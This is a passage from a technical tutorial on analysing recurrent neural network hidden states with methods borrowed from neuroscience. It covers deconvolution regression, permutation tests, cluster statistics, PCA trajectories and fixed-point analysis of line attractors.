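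### Regression on time-shifted event markers

Overlap can be undone by estimating the responses to all the events together. The method treats the activity at each step as a sum of responses to every recent event, each at its own lag:

$$h_t = b + \sum_{e}\sum_{\tau} \beta_e(\tau)\, s_e(t-\tau) + \varepsilon_t$$

The marker $s_e(t)$ is 1 at steps where an event of type $e$ occurs and 0 elsewhere. The constant $b$ is the unit's resting level, $\beta_e(\tau)$ is the unknown response to event type $e$ after $\tau$ steps, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the residual. Ehinger and Dimigen (2019), in *Unfold*, give a small example with two event types. At sample 25 of their recording, one type-A event is at its fifth time point, a type-B event is at its fourth, and another type-A event is at its first, so the model value is $\beta_A(5) + \beta_B(4) + \beta_A(1)$. Other samples contain other combinations,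 and together the samples determine each term.

To solve for the responses, one builds a matrix $S$ with a row for each time step and a column for each combination of event type and lag. Each column is a copy of the marker series, shifted by its lag. Least squares then gives

$$\hat{\beta} = (S^\top S)^{-1} S^\top h$$

The factor $S^\top h$ adds up the activity at each lag after the events, as ordinary averaging does. The factor $(S^\top S)^{-1}$ corrects for how often events fall at each distance from one another. If no epochs overlap, the result is the ordinary average.

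Smith and Kutas (2015), in *Regression-based estimation of ERP waveforms*, call the result a regression-based event-related potential. When a continuous input, such as the loudness of speech, replaces the markers, Crosse, Di Liberto and colleagues (2016), in *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox*, call the result of the same calculation a "temporal response function".

Two practical rules follow from the formula. The first is that the window of lags must cover the whole response, because the model assumes the response is zero outside the window and will assign any response there to the wrong lags. In the one-unit example, the response takes 21 steps to fall below 1%, so the window should be at least that long, even though the pulses are only five steps apart. The second rule is to subtract any baseline after the regression, when the previous event no longer contaminates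 it.

The correction can change conclusions. Smith and Kutas sorted 673 trials of a button-press task by reaction time. In the plain averages, a positive peak at about 350 milliseconds seemed to shift with reaction time, and the curves still differed after 800 milliseconds. The regression attributed both effects to a separate, large response tied to the button press, whose overlap with the stimulus response varied with reaction time. Some smaller differences between fast and slow trials remained. In *Neural correlates of error-monitoring and mindset*, an older correction method moved one peak by 33 milliseconds and made a previously significant interaction nonsignificant.

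### Regular rhythms

With perfectly periodic events, $S^\top S$ has no inverse, and infinitely many response curves fit equally well. If a pulse comes every five steps, each pulse has another five steps before it, so the columns for lag 0 and lag 5 are identical, apart from the first and last events. The data determine only the sum $\beta(0) + \beta(5) + \beta(10) + \dots$, which in the example is $1 + 0.33 + 0.11 + \dots = 1.49$, the settled peak.

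Software may return a plausible curve anyway. Ridge regression, a common remedy for unstable regressions that Crosse and colleagues recommend for speech, replaces $S^\top S$ with $S^\top S + \lambda I$, which favours small coefficients. With a window of ten lags, no constant and a very small $\lambda$, it would split the 1.49 evenly and report about 0.74 at both lag 0 and lag 5, where the true values are 1 and 0.33. The penalty makes the matrix invertible but adds no information about which lag the activity belongs to.

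Varying the spacing adds that information. Once some pulses have no other pulse five steps before them, the two columns differ and the regression can separate the lags. Smith and Kutas tested this on simulated recordings with a known response lasting 1,100 milliseconds and gaps between events of 200 to 400 milliseconds, so nearly four responses overlapped at any moment. The regression recovered the true curve from 2,000 events, while the plain average was entirely wrong.

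Varying the gaps is not enough without the regression. In the one-unit example, the baseline-corrected average still peaks at 0.87 when the gaps vary evenly between 3 and 7 steps.

Regression can recover differences between events even if their rhythm has to stay fixed. In another of Smith and Kutas's simulations, the stimuli came every 300 milliseconds but varied in some property, such as contrast. The regression could not recover the response common to all the stimuli, but it recovered the effect of the property, even though neighbouring stimuli were very similar. If a network receives flashes at a fixed rate, the estimated difference between a hidden unit's responses to two kinds of flash may therefore be accurate even when the average response to each kind is not.

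### When responses do not simply add up

The regression assumes that each event adds the same response whatever came before. This assumption fails in brains, as the title of *Neural Response Attenuates with Decreasing Inter-Onset Intervals Between Sounds* suggests, and in most recurrent networks. Suppose a unit follows $h_t = \tanh(0.8\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$. A pulse of 1 raises its activity by 0.76 if the unit is at rest. If its previous activity was 0.5, the same pulse makes its activity only 0.51 higher than it would have been without the pulse. When responses vary with context like this, the regression gives a kind of average over the contexts in the data. Smith and Kutas suggest comparing estimates from short and long gaps between events, because overlap alone cannot explain a difference between them.

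Events that vary in length also break the assumption that the response is the same each time. Skukies, Schepers and Ehinger (2025), in *Brain responses vary in duration*, simulated responses that stretched with the duration of the event. Analyses that ignored duration found false differences between conditions whose durations differed. Their best model let the response vary smoothly with duration, and it worked together with overlap correction even though longer events also left longer gaps. A unit that responds to phrases of two to ten words raises the same problem.

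With a network, a researcher can avoid much of this by choosing the input. Güçlü and van Gerven (2016), in *Modeling the dynamics of human brain activity with recurrent neural networks*, fed trained networks a long run of zeros to let the state settle, then a single step of ones, then zeros again. They subtracted the output just before the impulse and measured the delay of the peak, with no other event overlapping the response. But such an input resembles nothing in the training data, and a nonlinear network may respond to it quite differently than to the same event in its usual surroundings.

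A method closer to normal operation is to run a real sequence twice, with and without the event, and subtract one recording from the other at each step. In the pulse train, this gives the true response of 1, 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, even though the pulses are perfectly regular, and it needs no baseline. In text, deleting a word would shift everything after it, so one has to substitute another word, and the curve then shows the difference between the effects of the two words. With an agent, the change may alter its next action and therefore what it sees, so the later part of the curve mixes the event's effect on the state with the effect of new input. Replaying the recorded input instead of letting the agent act removes the effect of new input.

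## Testing whether a unit's time course matches an expected pattern

An average or a regression estimates how a unit responds to an event. To support a claim such as "this unit marks targets", the response must also match the pattern expected under that claim, more closely than an unrelated signal would. Judging the match by eye is unreliable because hidden activity is smooth and there are many units to choose from, so close matches can arise by chance. A proper test needs a prediction made in advance and an estimate of how often an equally close match would occur by chance.

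### Templates and match scores

A template is the time course that a hypothesis predicts for a unit. In continuous text, it is a function that assigns a number to every step, like the keyword function that Sellam and colleagues used in their system, DeepBase. A claim like "the unit tracks brackets" could correspond to several templates. One returns 1 from the opening bracket to the closing one, another returns 1 only at the two brackets, and a third returns the nesting depth. Because these curves differ, the researcher has to choose one before looking at the unit, or count each as a separate test.

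For repeated events, the template $s(\tau)$ gives the predicted difference between two event types at each lag $\tau$. Its shape can come from theory, earlier work or a part of the data not used in the test. Taking it from the test data would build that data's noise into the prediction.

There are several ways to score the match between the template and a unit's difference curve $d(\tau)$. The correlation $r$, the projection $p$ and the mean $a$ over a window $W$ are

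$$r = \frac{\sum_\tau (s-\bar{s})(d-\bar{d})}{\sqrt{\sum_\tau (s-\bar{s})^2 \sum_\tau (d-\bar{d})^2}}, \qquad p = \frac{\sum_\tau s\,d}{\sqrt{\sum_\tau s^2}}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{\tau \in W} d$$

The area in the window is $a$ times the number of steps, so it ranks units in the same order as the mean. The scores can disagree a lot. Suppose the template is 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and the window covers the middle three steps:

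| Difference curve | Correlation | Projection | Window mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Correlation ignores size, so a unit that barely moves can still have a perfect correlation if its shape matches the expected pattern. It is also sensitive to timing. The last curve has the right shape but comes one step late, and its correlation drops to 0.29. Correlation therefore suits a hypothesis about shape, while the window mean is better for one that doesn't specify the exact delay. The projection lies between them because it depends on both size and timing.

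DeepBase also offers mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships, and the Jaccard coefficient, which measures the overlap between the steps where a unit is strongly active and the steps the template marks. For groups of units, it trains a logistic regression to predict the template from all the units at once.

The projection and the window mean have a practical advantage: one can calculate them for each epoch separately. Every epoch then contributes a single number, and the test compares the numbers for the two event types. With 120 target and 600 nontarget epochs, and scores that have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both groups, the standard error of the difference in means is

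$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{120}+\tfrac{1}{600}} = 0.1\,\sigma$$

A true difference of 0.3 standard deviations is then three standard errors, which is fairly convincing for a single unit chosen in advance. More nontargets would help little, because the 120 targets contribute five-sixths of the variance in the estimated difference.

### What counts as an independent sample

The standard error above is correct only if the epochs are independent. Repeated runs on one sequence add no information, because the network is deterministic. Time steps within a sequence are not independent samples either, because each state depends on the one before.

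Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, describe the consequence for correlations between brain signals: when neighbouring values in each series resemble each other, the series contain fewer effective observations than time points. If the similarity decays geometrically with distance, and the neighbouring values correlate at $\rho_1$ in one series and $\rho_2$ in the other, a common approximation for the effective number is

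$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\,\frac{1-\rho_1\rho_2}{1+\rho_1\rho_2}$$

If a unit and a template each have a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps, a text of 1,000 steps is equivalent to only about 105 independent steps when measuring how well the two match. Chance correlations between them would then typically be around 0.1 in size, three times what a calculation that treats all 1,000 steps as independent gives.

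Hidden units are not independent samples because they receive the same input and one another's activity. If 40 of a network's 50 units respond to targets, their responses may all come from one signal that spread among them.

The right sample depends on the claim. For a claim about one trained network, the sample is the input sequence, or the epoch if the epochs are far enough apart. For a claim about what networks of this kind learn, the sample is the trained network, so a researcher has to train several from different random starts. Brain researchers face the same choice between trials and people. Maris and Oostenveld (2007) explain in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data* that the trial is the unit of observation in a study of one person, and they recommend leaving enough time between trials that the activity in one does not depend on the last. Overlapping windows cut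 from one recording do not meet this condition, so the whole recording session is a safer sample for them.

### Three ways to break the link

To test a score without relying on a formula for its standard error, one can rearrange the data many times to break the link between events and activity, recalculating the score each time. These scores form a null distribution. If $R$ rearrangements produce $k$ scores at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(R+1)$. The test is more convincing when the rearrangement preserves more of the data's structure.

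| Rearrangement | What stays the same | What it destroys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the event labels | Every epoch's time course and the number of epochs of each type | The link between an epoch and its type | Epochs must be interchangeable |
| Shift the event times in a circle | The spacing of events and nearly all of the unit's smoothness | The alignment of activity and events | Regular rhythms and slow trends |
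| Use another session's events | Smoothness and slow drift in both activity and events | The pairing of one session's activity with its own events | Few sessions, or sessions with the same layout |

Researchers usually shuffle labels to compare two event types. Maris and Oostenveld pooled the trials, randomly assigned them to two groups of the same sizes as the original conditions, and recalculated the score. They did this 1,000 times. They kept all of a trial's time points and sensors together, and a researcher should likewise keep all the steps and units of an epoch together. Shuffling individual time steps would destroy the smoothness of the activity and make the null distribution far too narrow.

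Shuffled labels sometimes need to keep the timing pattern of the real ones. Suppose six images flash in random order during each run, and one of them is the target. Randomly relabelling single flashes can put two targets next to each other, which may never happen in the real data. Picking one of the six images at random in each run and labelling all its flashes as targets preserves the spacing. A single run then allows only six assignments, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6, but four runs allow 1,296 assignments.

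Shifting event times works when a long sequence contains one kind of event. Every marker moves by the same random number of steps, and markers that pass the end re-enter at the beginning. If the events come every five steps, there are only five distinct alignments, apart from effects at the ends, so the p-value cannot be below 0.2. Joining the end to the beginning also causes problems if activity drifts over the sequence. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) avoids the join by sliding one series from $-N$ to $N$ steps along a segment of the other. The sliding series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time. The test rejects chance at level $\alpha$ only if the unshifted score is among the top $\alpha(N+1)$. With $N = 99$ and a 5% level, it must be among the top 5 of 199 scores. This strict threshold accounts for neighbouring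 shifts giving similar scores, but the test has half the power of an approximate version.

When a unit's activity drifts slowly, researchers need comparison events from outside that recording. They can score the activity from one text or session against its own events and against those of all the others. With 20 sessions, the smallest possible p-value for a single session is 1/20. This limit doesn't apply if a random generator produced the events, because researchers can run it again to create more sequences that could have occurred. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes this variant, called the pseudosession method.

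An agent's actions influence which events come next, so a new event sequence may be one that its recorded behaviour could never have produced. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) shows how to keep tests exact in this situation using conditional randomisation.

### The dispute over action-value neurons

A dispute in neuroscience shows how badly a standard test can fail with slow signals. Many researchers had reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose firing tracked an action value. This is the reward an animal expects from one particular action, such as turning left. A common model updates it after each choice of that action by

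$$Q(t+1) = Q(t) + \alpha\,(R(t) - Q(t))$$

where $R(t)$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With a small $\alpha$, the value changes slowly over many trials.

In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated a learner that chose between two actions over four blocks of trials with different reward probabilities. They regressed each neuron's spike count on the two action values and labelled it an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two was significant. Of the simulated neurons that did follow an action value, 42% met this criterion. So did 42% of simulated neurons whose firing rate drifted in a random walk unrelated to the task, although just under 10% would be expected by chance.

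This happened because the test treated trials as independent. Action values and random walks both drift, and over a few slow swings two drifting series often line up by accident. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also compared their simulated action values with recordings of real neurons from unrelated experiments, and 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex passed the test, as did 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Doubling the number of blocks did not help. For a random walk, more trials should produce more false positives, because the test's threshold falls as the number of trials grows while the accidental alignment does not average out.

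One remedy for false matches was to compare each neuron with the action values from other sessions as well as its own. A neuron counted as an action-value neuron only if it matched its own session's values better than nearly all the others. This reduced the share of random-walk neurons that counted to the chance level of about 10%, but the test also detected fewer of the genuine action-value neurons, 29% instead of 42%. In real recordings from the rat basal ganglia, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%.

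Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their own earlier recordings, mainly from rats choosing between two arms of a maze. They first checked each test on simulated neurons that were unrelated to the task but as autocorrelated as the real ones. The conventional test wrongly identified more than 10% of these neurons as significant, when the expected rate was 5%. Four stricter tests stayed near 5%: pairing with other sessions, pseudosessions, and two methods that keep the strength of each frequency in a neuron's activity but randomise its timing.

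On the real data, three of the four methods found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area tested except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth, which paired neurons with action values from other sessions, found somewhat fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that this method was too strict for their experiment. The better arm switched sides at every block and blocks had similar lengths, so the action values of any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. Another session's values could therefore fit a genuine action-value neuron almost as well as those from its own session.

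Simulations from both sides show that the conventional test is unreliable. The reply makes a good case for action-value signals in its own recordings, but it used different data, so it does not show that the neurons excluded in the 2018 reanalysis carry such signals.

The same error can arise whenever a slowly changing hidden unit is compared with a slowly changing template, such as the position in a document, the mood of a story or the time since an agent's last reward. A correlation of 0.5 over one long text may be due to chance. Scoring the unit against the same template computed from a few hundred other texts shows how large a correlation chance can produce. Another useful check, which Shin and colleagues made first, is to run the whole analysis on artificial units that drift at a realistic speed and count how many pass.

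### Searching many units and time steps

Testing 50 hidden units for a difference at each of 32 time steps requires 1,600 tests. If there are no real differences, an average of about 80 tests will be significant by chance at the 5% level. Because neighbouring steps are similar and units share inputs, false positives occur in runs, so one analysis may contain none and another several hundred. A long run of significant steps is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of significant results from independent tests.

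With 120 target and 600 nontarget epochs, noise alone gives an average absolute difference of about 0.08 standard deviations at each step, but the largest of 1,600 independent differences would typically be around 0.35. Automated searches involve even more comparisons. Sellam and colleagues scored up to 194,560 unit-template pairs, about 9,700 of which would pass a 5% test by chance. They warn that high scores from such a search can be false positives.

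The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 1,600 tests, a difference must exceed about 4.2 standard errors instead of 2. This guards against false positives, but it is often stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for the similarity between neighbouring steps. Using a template chosen in advance reduces the 32 steps to one score per unit, which leaves 50 tests and lowers the threshold to 3.3 standard errors.

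The maximum statistic accounts for similarity between units. After each shuffle of the labels, the researcher calculates a t-value (the difference divided by its standard error) for every unit and time step, and keeps only the largest absolute value. The value that 5% of these maxima exceed becomes the threshold for the real data. If many units carry nearly the same signal, the maxima are smaller, so the threshold is lower.

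Cluster-based tests gain more power by looking for differences that last. In Maris and Oostenveld's version, the researcher

1. calculates a t-value at each time step,
2. keeps the steps that exceed a threshold such as 2,
3. joins neighbouring steps of the same sign into clusters and adds up the t-values in each,
4. compares each sum with the largest cluster sums from shuffled data.

For example, in the t-values 1.2, 2.3, 3.1, 2.6 and 0.9, the middle three form a cluster with a sum of 8.0. None of these values would be significant after the Bonferroni correction, but the cluster may still be larger than nearly anything in the shuffled data. The threshold in the second step doesn't affect the rate of false alarms, but it does affect what the test can find, since a high threshold misses weak but lasting differences.

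Maris and Oostenveld tried the cluster test on magnetic recordings of brain activity from a person who heard sentences with either sensible endings or absurd ones, such as climbers reaching the top of the tulip. They compared the responses to the two kinds of ending at 151 sensors and 600 time points, which made 90,600 comparisons. None was significant after Bonferroni correction, but the cluster test found two significant clusters.

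Cluster-based tests of sensor recordings can group neighbouring sensors as well as adjacent time points. Hidden units have no such neighbours because their numbering is arbitrary. Clusters should therefore extend only over time within one unit, and the largest cluster sum across all units should serve as the comparison. Slow units then dominate the comparison because they produce long clusters by chance. For brief responses, the maximum statistic may be better.

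### Why a significant cluster does not date the effect

The p-value applies to the cluster as a whole, and the test rejects the hypothesis that the two conditions do not differ at any step. A cluster that runs from step 9 to step 20 therefore does not establish that the unit distinguishes targets from step 9 onwards. The cluster can start too early if noise just before the true start joins it, or too late if the weak beginning of a gradual response falls below the threshold.

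In *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, Rousselet (2024) measured the error in onset estimates across 10,000 simulated experiments with 50 trials per condition and a true onset at 160 milliseconds. The cluster test typically put the onset 34 milliseconds late, and was still 18 milliseconds late with 150 trials. The maximum statistic put it 44 milliseconds late, even though it controls errors at each time point. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false positives among all positives, was typically only 22 milliseconds late but put the onset too early in 32% of experiments. A simple algorithm that searches the series of squared t-values for an abrupt change performed best overall, with a typical error of 24 milliseconds.

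A more basic problem, which Rousselet also points out, is that an effect has an onset only if it is first absent and then present. A non-significant result at step 8 is not evidence that the effect was absent, so a change from non-significant to significant steps does not establish an onset.

Newer methods model the whole time course. In *Precise temporal localisation of M/EEG effects with Bayesian generalised additive multilevel models*, Nalborczyk and Bürkner fit a smooth curve that allows for differences between participants, and define the onset as the first moment when the odds of a positive difference exceed a chosen value. In their simulations of 20 participants, the estimated onset was 0.1 milliseconds late on average, compared with 6.6 milliseconds for the cluster test. The result depends on choices such as the odds threshold and how flexible the curve is, and a poorly fitting model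 could be no more accurate than the cluster test.

Running a sequence with and without the event shows a unit's onset for that sequence, which is the first step at which its activity differs between the two runs. Some natural inputs, such as brain recordings of targets, have no matching recording without the target, so the onset has to be estimated instead.

### Untrained networks, raw input and matched events

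A response can pass all these tests and still say little about what the network has learned. If targets differ from nontargets in the input, they will differ in almost any hidden unit, including one with random weights. For an Elman network with small activations, tanh is close to a straight line, and with $d_x$ as the difference curve of the inputs and $d_h$ as that of the hidden units,

$$d_h(\tau) \approx \sum_{k \ge 0} W_h^{\,k}\, W_x\, d_x(\tau - k)$$

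Each hidden unit's difference curve is a weighted sum of the input's present and past differences. With random weights, this sum would almost never be exactly zero.

A unit that copies its input can look more interesting than the input. Suppose one input channel is higher by 1 for three steps after a target. The activity of a unit with an input weight of 0.5 and a recurrent weight of 0.5 will then be higher by 0.5, 0.75, 0.88, 0.44 and 0.22 over five steps. Two arbitrary weights are therefore enough to make a unit seem to accumulate evidence and hold it after the input ends.

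Running the same test on the raw input shows how much of the match was already present in the input. The comparison should include simple transformations, such as delayed copies and running averages of each channel, since any recurrent unit can compute something like them. For text, the equivalent test is how well the last few characters predict the template. If a running average of one channel scores as high as the best hidden unit, the unit may just be passing on that channel's signal.

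An untrained network of the same shape shows how well the architecture can match the expected pattern without learning. Creating such a network takes almost no compute, so one can make 99 of them with different random weights, run the full search on each and record the best score. If the trained network's best score is the highest of the 100, the p-value is 0.01. Because the search is the same in every network, this comparison also corrects for picking the best unit. Training often enlarges the weights and therefore the activity, so the score should not depend on the size of the activity. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix gives a second kind of control network, which keeps the values of the weights but removes their learned arrangement.

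Sellam and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of an English-to-German translation network, which reads the English with two LSTM layers of 500 units each. Only the trained version contained single units that correlated strongly with a template. When a logistic regression could use all 1,000 units, the untrained version also did well on simple features such as full stops, but it did poorly on nearly all the more abstract ones, such as verb phrases. A high score for verb phrases is therefore much better evidence of an effect of training than a high score for full stops.

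A response that matches the expected pattern even in the untrained network can still be useful. Deverett and colleagues' timing agent did equally well with an untrained LSTM, so later layers can use responses that training did not create.

The remaining control is for other differences between the labeled events. Targets may be rarer than nontargets, nouns may be longer than verbs, and one type of event may tend to follow a particular kind of input. A unit that responds to any of these differences will match the template. Comparing the unit with the rearranged nulls won't expose this problem, because its activity really is linked to the labels. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found the same weakness in tests for neurons that represent action values. They simulated neurons that tracked the probability of choosing an action, in a learner that never computed action values. Because this probability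 is correlated with action value, 38% of the neurons were wrongly classified as action-value neurons.

The events therefore need to match in everything except the hypothesised feature. To test whether a unit responds to nouns, one could compare noun and verb uses of the same word, such as "walk", at the same position in sentences of the same length. With a network, editing the input is often easier. DeepBase checks a high-scoring unit by keeping a sentence's opening words fixed and replacing the next word in two ways, one that preserves the feature and one that removes it. In "He watched Rick and Morty", the activation of a unit that detects conjunctions should change little when "and" is replaced with "or", and much more when it is replaced with "chicken". DeepBase makes many such swaps and measures how clearly the two sets of activation changes separate.

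The example also shows that good matching is hard. "Chicken" is not a conjunction, is unexpected, and makes the sentence ungrammatical, so a unit that responds to surprising words would also pass the check. Adding swaps such as an unexpected conjunction, or a different word that fits the sentence, would separate these possibilities.

### Repeating the test

A result from one set of sequences should hold on new sequences that were not used to choose the unit, the template or the window. Ideally the network was not trained on the new sequences either, since a unit may respond to passages that the network has memorised. The new test needs no correction for the search because it involves only one unit and one score. A somewhat smaller effect is normal, because the search favours units whose scores happened to be high on the original sequences.

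Networks trained from other random starts need a different approach, because unit 17 in one network doesn't correspond to any particular unit in another. The researcher repeats the whole procedure in each network, selecting a unit by the same rule on one half of the sequences and scoring it on the other half. If there is no real effect and positive and negative scores are equally likely, the chance that all five of five networks score positive is 1 in 32. Five networks are therefore barely enough for significance at the 5% level, however many sequences each one processes.

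Some networks may lack such a unit because they spread the same information over many. In the translation network, Sellam and colleagues' regression selected 372 units of one layer for verbs, 62 for conjunctions and 9 for punctuation such as full stops. These counts depend on the regression's settings, but they suggest that a test of single units will detect punctuation far more easily than verbs. If that test fails in some of the networks, scoring all the units together can show whether the information is missing or spread across units.

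## Plotting the path of the whole hidden state

An event can be easy to decode from many hidden units that each respond weakly, but their mean may not show the response. Suppose a target shifts each of 400 hidden units by 0.05, half up and half down. The mean does not change, but the state vector moves by $\sqrt{400 \times 0.05^2} = 1$. If each unit varies independently between epochs with a standard deviation of 0.25, the background variation along the direction of the shift also has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the shift is four standard deviations.

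In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They plotted every unit of an LSTM over the first 150 tokens of a review and found the individual traces hard to interpret. Yet two or three weighted sums of the units captured about 90% of the variance in the hidden state.

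### From saved states to a path

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such weighted sums. To draw a path with it, a researcher can

1. stack the saved states from all sequences, conditions and time steps in one matrix, with a row for each step and a column for each unit, leaving out any padding;
2. subtract each unit's mean over all the rows, which gives a centred matrix $X$ with $M$ rows;
3. compute the covariance matrix and its eigenvectors;
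4. project every state onto the first two or three eigenvectors;
5. average the projected epochs of each condition at each lag, join the averages into a line, and mark the events on it.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are

$$C = \frac{1}{M-1}X^\top X, \qquad C v_k = \lambda_k v_k, \qquad z_k(t) = v_k \cdot (h_t - \bar{h})$$

The first principal component $v_1$ is the direction in which the states vary most. The second, $v_2$, is the direction at right angles to $v_1$ in which they vary most, and so on. Component $k$ accounts for a fraction $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ of the total variance.

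All conditions belong in the same matrix, because separate decompositions would give each condition its own axes. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) stacked the trajectories of many models over training in one matrix. They then added two kinds of idealised solution to the plot but not to the decomposition, so these reference points could not influence the axes. The readout vector can go into a plot of hidden states in the same way, as an arrow. The first two components in that paper held only 27.5% of the variance, so a plot of those two did not show most of the movement. The axis labels should give each component's share of the variance.

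Drawing a dot at every step shows the state's speed as well as its direction, because the dots are closer together where the state moves slowly. Paths that cross in the plot may be far apart in the dimensions not plotted. If two runs of a deterministic network reach the same state and then receive the same inputs, they follow the same path from then on.

For an LSTM, the next step depends on both $h_t$ and $C_t$, so a path of $h_t$ alone leaves out part of the state. Putting both in one matrix includes the whole state, but cell values can be much larger than 1 and may then dominate the components. Long sequences also dominate them, because a 200-word review contributes ten times as many rows as a 20-word one.

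### Averaging before or after the decomposition

If the axes are fixed, averaging before projecting gives the same result as averaging afterward, because projection is linear. But axes computed from averages can differ from those computed from single epochs.

Suppose the response to an event has a variance of 1 along one direction, while unrelated activity has a variance of 4 along another. A decomposition of the single epochs puts the unrelated activity first. Averaging 100 epochs beforehand cuts the variance of the unrelated activity to 0.04, so the response comes first. *Uncertainties in Signal Recovery from Heterogeneous and Convoluted Time Series* (Legenkaia, Bourdieu and Monasson, 2024) describes how too much noise can make the top component miss the true direction altogether.

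Averaging first therefore makes sense for studying the response to a repeated event. But it removes the differences between sequences, which are sometimes of interest. Maheswaranathan and colleagues decomposed the unaveraged states from 1,000 reviews. Reviews have no common event to align, and the network's running prediction differs from one review to the next. A useful compromise is to compute the axes from the averages and plot single epochs on them, which shows how far the epochs scatter around the average path.

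If all conditions share a large response, such as a rise after any flash, the first component will mostly reflect that response. Subtracting the average over conditions at each lag before the decomposition leaves only the differences between conditions.

### States where the network stands still

A path shows where the state went on particular inputs. To find out why it went there, researchers can look for fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. Sussillo and Barak (2013) introduced this approach for trained recurrent networks in *Opening the Black Box*.

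For example, a single unit with no input that follows $h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1})$ has fixed points at 0, 0.859 and −0.859. Each step multiplies a small displacement from a fixed point by roughly the slope of the update there, $1.5(1-h^2)$. At 0 the slope is 1.5, so the displacement grows by half at each step. At ±0.859 the slope is 0.39, so the displacement shrinks to 39% of its previous size. A brief positive pulse therefore sends the unit from 0 to 0.859, and a negative one sends it to −0.859. The unit stays there after the pulse ends, so its activity records the pulse's sign.

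In a large network, a computer has to search for the fixed points. With $F$ as the update and $N$ as the number of units, it minimises

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

starting from many states that the network visits in normal operation. Simply running the network until it settles would find only the stable points. The minimisation also finds saddle points, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along a few. It can also stop at slow points, where $q$ is small but not zero. These are still useful if the state barely drifts during a sequence. A common threshold is $q < 10^{-8}$, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.0001 per unit and step.

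Near a fixed point $h^*$, the network behaves almost like a linear system:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

Here $\Delta h_t$ is the displacement from $h^*$, and the two matrices contain the derivatives of the update with respect to the previous state and the input. The eigenvalues of $J_{\text{rec}}$ correspond to the slope in the one-unit example. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ has a time constant of $|1/\log|\lambda||$ steps.

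| Eigenvalue | Effect on a small displacement | Time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves at every step | 1.4 steps |
| 0.99 | Loses 1% at every step | 99 steps |
| 0.9 ± 0.3i | Rotates once in about 20 steps while shrinking by 5% per step | 19 steps |
| 1.5 | Grows by half at every step | 2.5 steps |

The point is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude, and it is a saddle if some are larger and others smaller. Papers that write the network as a differential equation instead compare the real part of each eigenvalue with 0.

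Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to hold three independent bits, each of which a brief pulse could set to +1 or −1. From 600 starting states, their search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test whether the network used a saddle to switch between memories, they increased the size of one pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. The path moved closer to the saddle with each step until it crossed to the other memory. This test is more convincing than the plot because it predicts what the network does on inputs outside its normal range.

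Fixed points also depend on the input. In a second network, a constant input set the frequency of a sine wave the network had to produce. For each of 51 frequencies, Sussillo and Barak ran the search with the matching input and found one unstable fixed point in the middle of the oscillation. Each point existed only for its own input.

### A line of fixed points in sentiment networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of recurrent network trained on three sets of reviews. Their most detailed example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, in which they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a nearly straight line aligned with the readout weights. This is a line attractor, meaning that the state returns quickly to the line after a disturbance but stays wherever on the line it lands.

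Such a line can store a running total. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards the positive end, words like "horrible" pushed it towards the negative end, and neutral words had little effect. Along the line, the slowest pattern of activity had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the slowest pattern would retain 84% of the first word's effect, and the next two would each retain only 17%.

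The single-unit traces were so hard to read because each unit mixes the slow running total with brief responses to individual words. In an event-related average for "amazing", the word's lasting effect on the total would appear as a step that does not return to baseline, so an analysis designed to detect brief peaks could miss it.

Setting the input to zero was reasonable because the average word vector in this network was very close to zero, and using that average instead did not change the results. When the researchers started the network from states it had visited and gave it no input, it almost stopped moving within a few steps. The linear approximation also predicted each next state with only small errors. This accuracy matters because the theorem that usually justifies linearisation does not cover eigenvalues of size exactly 1, and a perfect line attractor would have one.

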